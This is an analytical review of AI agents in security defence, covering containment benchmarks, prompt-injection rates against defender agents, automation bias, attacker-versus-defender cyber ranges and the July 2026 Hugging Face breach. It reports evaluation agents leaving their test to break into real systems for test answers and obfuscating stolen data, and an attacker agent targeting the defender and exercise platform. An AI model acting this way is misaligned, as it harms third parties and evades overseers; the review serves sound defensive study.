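All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often cut off something harmless as well. About three in ten of their containment actions were wrong. GPT-5.2 started containment at around step 4, usually before the attacker had moved to a second machine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for about 70% of the exercise before acting, and it took wrong actions in the fewest exercises. Barnes takes this as evidence that some models already have a degree of restraint.

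Claude Sonnet 4.5's low false-positive rate comes mostly from acting less often. Every exercise included a real attack, but it contained nothing in 15 of its 40. In the 25 exercises where it did act, it cut off at least one wrong target in 18, or 72%. The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5's extra investigation therefore seems to have done little to improve its choice of targets. It had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 39.2% of its containment actions, hardly more than GPT-5.2.

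The average score is a poor guide to which model is safest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest score, and GPT-5.2, which made wrong cuts in the most exercises, comes second. The points explain why. If an action has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5

which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Even after the 0.1 for the step, an agent gains on average by isolating any machine that is more than 40% likely to be compromised. Once it reaches the cap on penalties, further mistakes cost it almost nothing. Barnes acknowledges that the score alone isn't enough for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

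Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with points like these. It made a wrong cut in 70% of exercises and scored 47.5% for correct containment. Such points may be the wrong way to teach restraint, but Barnes calls the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't rule out teaching restraint through training.

With 40 exercises per model, the differences between DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 are too small to mean much. Barnes lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty used, so the models may have faced each one twice. The instructions also listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which could have encouraged the models to act. Without a human baseline, it isn't clear how many machines or accounts an experienced analyst would wrongly cut off with 15 steps.

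It is also unclear how much a correct early action helps. Barnes writes that the attack develops unless the agent contains it, but also describes the attacker in the published timelines as advancing regardless of what the defender does. If the second description is right, OpenSec can show the harm from acting too soon but not from acting too late.

### Text planted to mislead the agent

An agent investigating a phishing attack has to read material that the attacker wrote. The attacker can plant text in it to steer the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Barnes worries that attackers could use this to make a company's own agent cut off healthy systems.

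The scenarios contain three kinds of planted text. Crude attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 0–7% of cases. Text written to fit the agent's security work succeeded in 15–25%, and GPT-5.2 was the most vulnerable to it. Complex text, which might unfold over several steps or mix languages, succeeded in 0–10%. Caution about containment offered little protection, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was cautious but still followed text written to fit its work 20% of the time.

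These rates may be too low. The program counts a success only when the agent's command includes something from the planted text, such as a domain or machine name that appears nowhere else. It could miss cases where the text led an agent to isolate a real server that was also in the ordinary logs, or to leave a compromised one alone.

### Data loss against downtime in SOC-bench

OpenSec applies the same penalty for isolating a spare laptop as for isolating the payroll server. That simplification is hard to defend in a ransomware attack, because the malware keeps locking files until it is stopped, but shutting down machines to stop it can halt the business.

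Cai and colleagues base their proposed test, SOC-bench, on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that shut down its pipeline in 2021 after ransomware infected its business computers. The simulated network has file servers, remote-access servers and industrial equipment, with only weak barriers between them. Agents would have five tasks: detecting the attack, examining the file systems, working out what data the attacker stole, identifying the attacker's methods, and recommending containment. They would get no hints about how one task relates to another, so an agent would have to realise for itself that signs of encryption on one server are a reason to disconnect the next.

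The trade-off comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that isolating a machine costs D in downtime, and that leaving it connected costs L if the ransomware is on it. If isolation prevents the whole loss, the agent should isolate the machine when

p × L > D

where *p* is the probability that the ransomware is there. Take an office file server with a downtime cost of $50,000 and a possible loss of $500,000. Isolation makes sense once *p* passes 10%. For a server that schedules fuel deliveries, with a downtime cost of $3 million and a possible loss of $4 million, *p* would have to pass 75%. An agent that is 50% sure about both should isolate the file server and keep investigating the other. Under OpenSec's points, it would gain on average by isolating both.

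These figures are invented. A real agent would also have to estimate how far the ransomware could spread from each machine, and know what every server does and who depends on it. Antipov (2026) points out that many companies lack such an inventory, in a Russian article on AI investigators in security centres, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*. Without an inventory, an agent could cut the company off from its own backups.

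SOC-bench is still a design, which Cai and colleagues published in March 2026 without results for any model. One of their principles is to score only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. OpenSec's measure of whether the agent checked its target first would be a useful addition, because an agent that isolates the right server by luck could isolate the wrong one next time.

### The NCSC's case for caution

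Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders can't give agents as much freedom as attackers can. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, such as whether a program can exploit a particular flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's point that attacks give automated tools a clear signal of success, because the stolen access works or the malware makes contact. Defence often has no such signal. At the shop, an end to the alerts would look like success even if the attacker's scheduled task was still waiting to run.

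Mistakes can also harm defenders more than attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems that the business needs. A patch can take down remote access for the whole staff, and a firewall rule can block customers. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that takes down the company's IT. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

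Many obstacles to better defence have nothing to do with technical skill. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, scheduling patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An agent could write the firewall rule in seconds, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

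The argument is convincing for containment and repair but much weaker for investigation. An agent that only reads logs or a copy of a disk can't take down a server, so a company could let it hunt for threats freely and still keep a person in charge of every decision to cut off a machine or account. The prediction that attackers will pull ahead is also unconfirmed. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

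Chismon doesn't reject agents for defence, and the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. He proposes that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judge each form of automation by five factors. The table applies these factors to the two choices in the invented exercise.

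| Factor | Reset the bookkeeper's account | Isolate the payroll server on payday |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Everyone on the payroll |
| Impact | A few minutes of lost work | Late wages |
| Criticality | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | The effects are well known | Other systems may depend on the server |
| Reversibility | A new password restores access | Reconnecting is easy, but the payment date has passed |

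A company could reasonably let an agent reset most accounts by itself but require approval before it isolates a server. The factors leave out the harm a delay can cause, though. If the attacker was already copying the payroll records, waiting an hour for approval might do more damage than the outage from isolating the server.

Chismon considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem, and the NCSC planned to publish a research agenda on it. In the meantime, he advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

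### How many companies use agents for defence

*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 25% of the security teams in an October 2026 Flashpoint survey were using agents for defence and 20% were running a closed pilot. Another 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans. Palmer gives no sample size, and Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, has a commercial interest in the market.

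Four fifths of the teams were using, testing or considering agents, so the headline's "reluctant" is only partly fair. The reluctance is mostly about how much authority to give agents. Teams used them to look up information and rank alerts, and some let them block internet addresses, but fewer were comfortable letting them take actions that directly affected operations. One respondent said that a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one, which fits GPT-5.2's results in OpenSec.

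### Does human approval catch the mistakes?

The usual remedy is to have a person approve the agent's decisions, but people can be too ready to agree with a machine. Antipov reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The figure probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's trial of its own product, because the numbers match closely.

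Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each of them to classify 25 real emails, reported by Microsoft employees, as malicious or not. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved. Pay depended on both speed and accuracy.

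The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For some malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and added an explanation that would suit a similar harmless email. He did the reverse for some harmless ones. Each analyst's queue included one mistake of each kind. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct.

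| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The "three times" (more precisely, 2.7 times) comes from the last row. It applies only to emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and each analyst saw just one of those. Across all five malicious emails in a queue, the figures imply that analysts with the agent missed about 19% and the control group about 18%. The agent's verdicts made analysts much worse at catching the attacks the agent had missed, which is the purpose of human approval, but had little effect on how many attacks they missed overall.

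Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close those cases itself, as Microsoft's product already does. This saves a lot of time when few emails are malicious. But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch those if the agent closed the cases.

The third row is more relevant to containment, because someone approving a request to isolate a server is checking a claim that something is malicious. Bono says the analysts didn't accept such claims automatically, since the difference between 54% and 48% could be chance. But they still accepted more than half of the agent's false alarms. Only five emails were of this kind, and classifying an email is a different job from approving an outage, so the true figure for containment could be much higher or lower.

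Even so, the result casts doubt on more optimistic estimates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate the effect of analysts reviewing alerts before anyone acts on them. When they review every alert instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, and detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5% because analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks. The 0.7% rate implies that analysts let through only about 5% of the false alarms they see. If they let through 54%, as in Bono's trial, the rate would be about 7.7%. Review would then remove roughly half of the system's false alarms, while still adding a similar number of missed attacks.

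Analysts were more sceptical in a working security centre. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven cases in which analysts flatly disagreed with an AI assistant, closing as harmless what it had called malicious. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a background link about password-stealing malware as evidence that the malware was on the machine. These cases show that analysts will overrule an alarm, but none involved rejecting a verdict of "harmless".

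Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Showing people the evidence may not be enough to prevent it, since Bono's analysts could see the emails, the technical files and the agent's explanation. Analysts are also short of time. In a survey by the security company Vectra AI, cited by Antipov, organisations received almost 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled.

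Security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance above hallucination as a risk, and most wanted a person involved in decisions. One participant wanted developers to tune models towards false positives, arguing that a person can review and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack does far more harm. That advice suits an agent that only raises alerts, but not one that can isolate machines without approval.

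## Defending a live network in Dynamic Cyber Ranges

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave a language model administrator rights over a running network while another model attacked it, then counted the machines that were compromised. The defenders' commands were real, unlike those of OpenSec's agents, and nobody approved them. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, ran the study with CYBER RANGES, which builds practice networks for armed forces and governments.

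In every defended run, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. It had standard security-testing tools and knew only the addresses where it could start. The defender was either another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics that a company can run on its own computers without sending logs outside the company. The defenders knew much more. On the larger networks, they had a map, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring system. The researchers gave no tactical advice during a session and only typed "continue" when an agent paused.

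### Three places to put a defender

The simpler tests ran on MHBench, an open-source platform that builds virtual networks of up to 30 machines. Each machine holds a flag, which is a file with a unique code that only an administrator can read. The attacker has an hour to collect as many flags as it can. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 flags on eight undefended networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added defenders to two of these networks. The small one has two web servers and four databases, and the large one has ten web servers, ten staff computers and ten databases.

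Dynamic Cyber Ranges tested three arrangements of defending agents. In the first, one agent guards a single machine at a likely bottleneck. In the second, every machine has its own agent, and the agents don't coordinate. In the third, one agent controls all the machines and can send the same changes to all of them at once.

| Defender's position | Flags lost, small network (of 6) | Flags lost, large network (of 30) |
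|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 | 20 |
| One web server | 4 | 18 |
| One database | not tested | 20 |
| One staff computer | not tested | 20 or 21 |
| Every machine, one agent each | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

The table covers one session for each combination of network, position and defending model, plus one undefended session per network. The two models' results differed only on the staff computer, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21 flags and alias2-mini lost 20.

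Guarding one machine helped little because the networks had no single machine that the attacker had to get through. In the small network, the defender secured the first web server, but the attacker got in through the second, which had the same flaw, then found login keys and opened all four databases. In the large network, guarding one of ten identical web servers left nine ways in. Guarding a database made no difference because the attacker never reached the databases, even when nobody was defending them.

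Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report each result as the percentage of flags that the attacker failed to capture, which makes the weak placements look more effective than they were. The database guard scores 33% even though it changed nothing, because the attacker also missed ten of the 30 flags when there was no defender. Captures fell from 100% to 0% on the small network and from 67% to 0% on the large one, although the paper says they fell from 100% on both.

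Using one agent to control everything was by far the cheapest way for Claude Opus 4.6 to reach zero on the large network, costing $1.31 compared with $63 for 30 separate agents. A single agent can also do the most damage, since a bad command can reach every machine at once.

### What the defenders did to reach zero

On the large network, the successful defenders set every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default. This made every server unreachable to the attacker, and probably to customers and staff too. The researchers had told the defenders that keeping services running was critical. However, the score counts only flags, so a defender that switched off all 30 machines would have earned the same score, and the paper reports no check that any service still worked.

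Something similar happened when Claude Opus 4.6, the lone guard on the large network's web server, blocked all traffic before adding any exceptions. This cut off both the server and itself. The attacker lost access to that server and to the staff computer behind it, so the mistake counted as two flags saved.

This also helps explain why the small model did as well as the large one. Blocking all traffic takes only a few lines of configuration, and alias2-mini finished securing its machines in 3–5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4–15. Their equal scores are weak evidence of which would better protect a network that has to keep serving its users.

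In every zero result on MHBench, the defenders were securing machines that nobody had yet entered, so they never responded to a break-in. Without defenders, the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the small network and 22 minutes on the large one. The defenders would have finished by then.

### The enterprise and military networks

The networks from CYBER RANGES are closer to real ones. They have mail servers, monitoring software, several layers of firewalls, and Windows domains, in which a central server called a domain controller manages logins for a group of machines. The enterprise scenario simulates a technology company, and the military intelligence scenario simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Both networks also contain malware and other traces of a staged earlier intrusion for the defenders to clean up. The defenders started 30 minutes before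 the attacker, and sessions had no fixed time limit.

| Scenario | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
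| Military | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 of 15 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The impossible machine count of "16 of 15" includes machines belonging to the earlier, staged intruder. The paper describes the enterprise network as having about 20 machines, but its results use the 13 that the attacker discovered. The text also mentions five undefended military sessions, while the paper's list has the four shown here.

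The paper's headline range for attacker success under defence, 0–55%, is also selective. The 55% means the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 without a defender. The range excludes the single-machine guards on MHBench and alias2-mini's enterprise run, in which the attacker took as many machines as without a defender.

In the enterprise scenario, the reported 45% reduction is the fall from 11 machines to six, and the defended session lasted almost three times as long. But both figures are comparisons with the better of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also stopped at six machines, because some workstations crashed. With only one defended run, it's hard to know how much of the reduction the defender caused.

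The delay is more convincing. The decisive step in this attack was copying the password data for every account from the domain controller. The attacker managed this after about four and a half hours against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an hour and 44 minutes against alias2-mini, which barely obstructed it. That suggests Opus made the attacker take roughly 2.6 times as long, although this again rests on a single run with each defender.

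The military result is only limited evidence that the defence worked. The attacker needed about 48 hours over four sessions to take 16 machines, and the defended session lasted less than seven hours. The first undefended session is a fairer comparison. In it, the attacker took three firewalls in just over four hours. But the attacker took nothing in the run against alias2-mini, which never noticed the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 may well have stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attack could also have failed on its own.

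### Two defences by Claude Opus 4.6

During its half-hour in the military run, the defender found malware that a Windows policy was installing from the government agency's domain controller, and removed both the malware and the policy. It also replaced an expired certificate so that a monitoring tool would work again, and added 17 firewall rules.

The attacker then scanned the mail servers and tried to guess passwords. The monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts, and the defender detected the attack 32 minutes after it started. Sixteen minutes later, the defender had blocked the attacker's address on both outer firewalls and all three mail servers. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block before the researchers ended the session.

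Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list several gaps the defender left. A reboot would have erased the firewall rules. Some applications still had their factory passwords. An unsecured remote-access console also let the attacker partly bypass the block, but the attacker had no valid password there.

The enterprise run went wrong because of a similar gap. The defender changed every password in the domain and twice reset the key that the domain uses to issue logins, a standard way of shutting out an intruder. It also blocked the attacker's address after more than 6,000 password guesses. But it did not change the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that system, read a domain administrator's new password and used it to take over the domain. The attacker then used Velociraptor, a tool for investigating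 a company's machines remotely, to run commands on six machines.

A human administrator could easily make the same mistake. After changing a password, an agent could check for it by searching the logs for the new password. Detecting the attacker would be harder, because the attacker was now using a real password and the company's own tools. An alert about password guessing wouldn't reveal that, and a search for malware might not either.

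### What the small model noticed and missed

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* claims in its abstract that alias2-mini detected the enterprise attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6. However, it reports detection times of about 20 minutes for alias2-mini and about two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of about six times.

Even that may be generous, because at least some of what alias2-mini blocked seems to have been legitimate. It noticed suspicious connections from one part of the network and blocked that whole part on two machines. According to the paper's list of actions, the block stopped connections from the monitoring system's own software.

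Spotting the connections didn't help alias2-mini defend the network. It launched 66 agents in parallel, most of them working on things unrelated to the attack. It changed no domain passwords, secured no Windows machines and left the monitoring system open. The attacker guessed the outer firewall's password within 15 minutes, and later found a domain administrator's password in the monitoring data. Four hours in, the defence ended when one of alias2-mini's agents turned off password logins on the machine it was running the defence from, without first setting up a login key.

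In the military scenario, alias2-mini made six dashboards and wrote incident response plans. It put its firewall rules on its own machine rather than on the network's firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attack was hitting the public mail servers. The existing defences held anyway, mainly because the passwords were strong and the login system limited repeated guesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report all this but still count the run among those in which the small model matched the large one.

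Dynamic Cyber Ranges attributes alias2-mini's failures mostly to instructions written for Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that smaller models need more explicit guidance. That is plausible, and rewriting the instructions and rerunning the scenario would have tested it. A gap in ability may also have contributed, since alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench.

Alias Robotics makes both alias2-mini and the harness, although the paper declares no competing interests. The company's promotional article about the research, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, calls Dynamic Cyber Ranges "the only viable mechanism" for keeping national defence algorithms from falling behind attackers. The study supports the general idea of testing attackers and defenders together much more strongly than it supports the company's model.

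### Did any defender remove an intruder?

The four defended runs on the larger networks are the only ones in which a defender had anything to clean up.

| Run | Traces of the earlier intrusion | Did the new attacker get in? | Did the defender remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Claude Opus 4.6 | Removed nothing | Yes | No |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | Removed a malicious service, a webshell and extra user accounts | Yes | No |
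| Military, Claude Opus 4.6 | Removed malware and the policy that installed it | No | Nothing to remove |
| Military, alias2-mini | Noticed a sign of past lateral movement, removed nothing | No | Nothing to remove |

In both runs where the attacker got in, the defender failed to remove it. The successful military defence was a response in that the agent noticed an attack and blocked it, but the attacker was still outside the network.

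The second column has the best evidence of clean-up. alias2-mini removed a backdoor that Claude Opus 4.6 had left in place on the enterprise network, which suggests that the stronger model isn't always more thorough. Claude Opus 4.6 did remove a persistence mechanism in the military scenario, since deleting only the malware would have let the Windows policy reinstall it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't list everything the earlier intruder left, so we can't calculate what share of it the defenders missed. They also don't say whether alerts had pointed to the malware, which leaves open whether either agent found a trace that no alert had flagged. Checking these networks against a checklist like SecRespond's after each session would answer both questions.

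Detection was probably easier than it would be in a real attack. The researchers had told the attacker to work slowly and quietly, but it scanned noisily and made thousands of password guesses. In one military run it also sent 21 phishing emails, but the network had no staff to open them. The lack of staff also made the defenders' job easier because nobody complained when a firewall rule blocked something useful.

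### The defender as a target

A defending agent holds the passwords to the machines it protects, so breaking into the agent can be easier than breaking into the network. In one early session, the attacking and defending agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for every machine it defended. The attacker used these passwords to get past everything the defender had done. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

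When the attacker couldn't reach the systems it was meant to attack, it also targeted the defender's machine and the platform running the exercise, until the researchers prohibited this. Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

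This is a reason for companies not to put every administrator password in one agent's instructions, even though the agent that controlled all the machines did best on MHBench. A company could instead give the agent temporary access to each machine as needed, but that would slow the agent down, and speed is its main advantage as a defender.

### Attack-and-defence contests and Locked Shields

Attack-and-defence contests are a more limited way of testing both sides at once. Each team patches its own vulnerable services while trying to break into those of its opponents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) required agents to keep their services available, which rules out the tactic that won on MHBench. Models had success rates of 20–40% in these contests, compared with about 70% on tests of security knowledge. Combining a model with a suitable harness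 improved results by up to 2.6 times. These figures don't separate defence from attack, so they don't show how well the models patched.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that another study, by Balassone and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, found no statistically significant difference between attacking and defending agents in such contests. A real difference could still go undetected in a small number of contests. Other researchers can't rerun the study in its original setting because the commercial platform that hosted the contests has closed.

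Locked Shields, an annual exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, is much larger. Teams of human experts defend networks while other experts attack them. In 2025, Dijk and colleagues explored how language models could automate some of the defenders' work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite this study but say that all earlier work used agents as test subjects or one-off tools, not as defenders that stay on a network throughout an attack.

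*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lacks a comparison with human teams, which exercises could provide. Anthropic describes competitions as a way to evaluate models and mentions the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers. Giving an agent and a student team identical networks to defend would show whether forgetting the monitoring system's password is a typical human mistake or an unusually bad one.

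### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own cyber ranges for measuring how well models can carry out attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, says that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and didn't penalise models for setting off alerts.

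AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", so Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had not done so. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, and its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

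Zero Energy's defensive tools include automated protection on its machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). But it has no security operations centre, and no people or AI agents respond to the attack. None of the ranges AISI has described so far includes an active defender.

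The result overstates the danger to an ordinary company in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, one of Windows' main protections wasn't running, and a router error gave the attackers a better starting position than intended, as Zorz reports. In other ways the network was harder to attack than most, because it was small and new and lacked the forgotten accounts and old software that build up in a real company.

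In the enterprise scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 relied entirely on default, reused or exposed passwords, so a defender that had fixed them all would probably have stopped it. The Astra models, however, ran experiments and built their own tools to get into a network that experts had spent five months designing and securing. Securing machines in advance may delay attackers like these but not keep them out, so finding them once they are inside matters more.

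A defender would have time to look for the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted about 15 hours, around 19 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6 took to detect and block its attacker in the military scenario (48 minutes). Whether a defender would notice the attack in that time depends on how much noise it makes and whether anyone can recognise it. Zero Energy had nobody watching for attacks.

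## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its production systems while OpenAI was testing how well the models behind them could hack. The agents had reached the internet and were looking for the answers to the test. Nobody directed their individual steps. OpenAI reported in August that an unreleased research model did most of the hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

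Hugging Face's defenders also used AI, to detect the break-in and then to work out what had happened. The attack wasn't staged as a test, so there was no list of correct findings to check theirs against.

### From first activity to disclosure

Hugging Face published the fullest account from the defenders, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises it and gives many of the times below, which are in UTC.

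| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered, outside its systems |
| Friday 10 July | They find 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| Saturday 11 July | They read secrets from a production machine, then run their own commands on others like it |
| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator rights on several clusters (groups of machines that run programs together) |
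| Weekend of 11–12 July | Alerts go off, but the system pages nobody |
| Monday 13 July | The security team cuts off the agents' network access, and the last recorded action follows at 14:14 |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, with the entry routes closed and the compromised machines rebuilt |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI links the breach to its own models and tells Hugging Face |
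| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The recovered actions cover four and a half days because they include preparations elsewhere.

The human response probably began on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* (Valverde, 2026) puts the time before detection at about three days, slightly longer than the agents were in the company's systems.

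### Alerts that reached nobody

Early alerts went unanswered. They arrived over a weekend with too low a severity rating, so nobody on call got a page, according to SANS, a security training institute that drew on a debrief Hugging Face gave to security leaders.

Accounts differ on whether the software had already connected the alerts by then. Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its telemetry, and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Correlation matters because many of the agents' actions would look harmless in isolation. For example, a data-processing program requested credentials from the cloud service, and a new device joined the company's private network. Either could be routine automation, but they are much more suspicious if the same machine is behind both.

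Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the software combined the signals into a coherent warning but failed to raise its severity and page anyone. noze writes that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. The disclosure fits Hatagale's account better, but it doesn't include when the signals were combined.

The difference affects what Hugging Face needed to fix. A better paging rule might have been enough if the software had recognised the attack, but otherwise there was no serious warning to page anyone about. Hugging Face says it has since improved both its detection and its alerting. It says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, but this still depends on the software rating the severity correctly.

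SANS recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event is critical. It also recommends planting decoy credentials, and says Hugging Face's team admitted that it should have had some. Decoys make severity much easier to judge, because no legitimate user has a reason to touch one, so a company can safely treat any use as urgent.

The delay let the agents get further into Hugging Face's systems. They gained administrator rights on several clusters late on Saturday, and the last recorded action came almost 40 hours later. By noze's daily counts, about 5,000 of the 17,600 recorded actions took place on Sunday and Monday, when the agents explored the internal network and got into private source code. Cutting them off on Saturday night could have prevented most of this.

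Tests such as SIR-Bench and ALERT-BENCH would not have revealed the failure, because they count an attack as caught once the agent escalates it and don't check whether the warning reaches a person in time. Letting the triage software isolate machines might not have helped, since software that rated the attack as minor would probably not have isolated them.

People can underestimate an alert in the same way. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders investigating another alert discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but hacking evaluations resumed two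 days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

### Rebuilding the attack from the agents' own logs

Once the defenders knew about the intrusion, they had to work out which of the attacking agents' thousands of actions had done damage. Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses that defenders can search for on other machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

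By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the events, or 0.3%, sent stolen data out. Most of the others were failed attempts, and some made little sense. The security company Elastic lists signs that helped Hugging Face's responders recognise an automated attacker, including repeating commands that had already worked and following skilled moves with pointless ones. Some apparent decoys may therefore have been the result of confusion rather than deception.

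The agents had also scrambled much of their data. They compressed it, split it into pieces and combined it with a secret key using XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, the letter K is stored as 01001011. The key 00101010 turns it into 01100001, the letter a, and applying the same key again turns it back into K. Anyone searching the logs for a stolen password would have to undo these steps first to find it.

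The attacking agents had left the key in their logs. GLM 5.2, the language model Hugging Face used for this work, helped identify the method and decode the data. According to noze, an ordinary text search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets the team eventually recovered. The rest were mostly access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords.

This is the best evidence in the case that AI found something an easier search would have missed. A stolen token that isn't on the defenders' list may keep working, like the key at the invented shop. But the quarter is a share of the secrets Hugging Face eventually found, so it doesn't measure how many the team never found. A skilled analyst with the same logs might also have spotted the key, although probably not as quickly.

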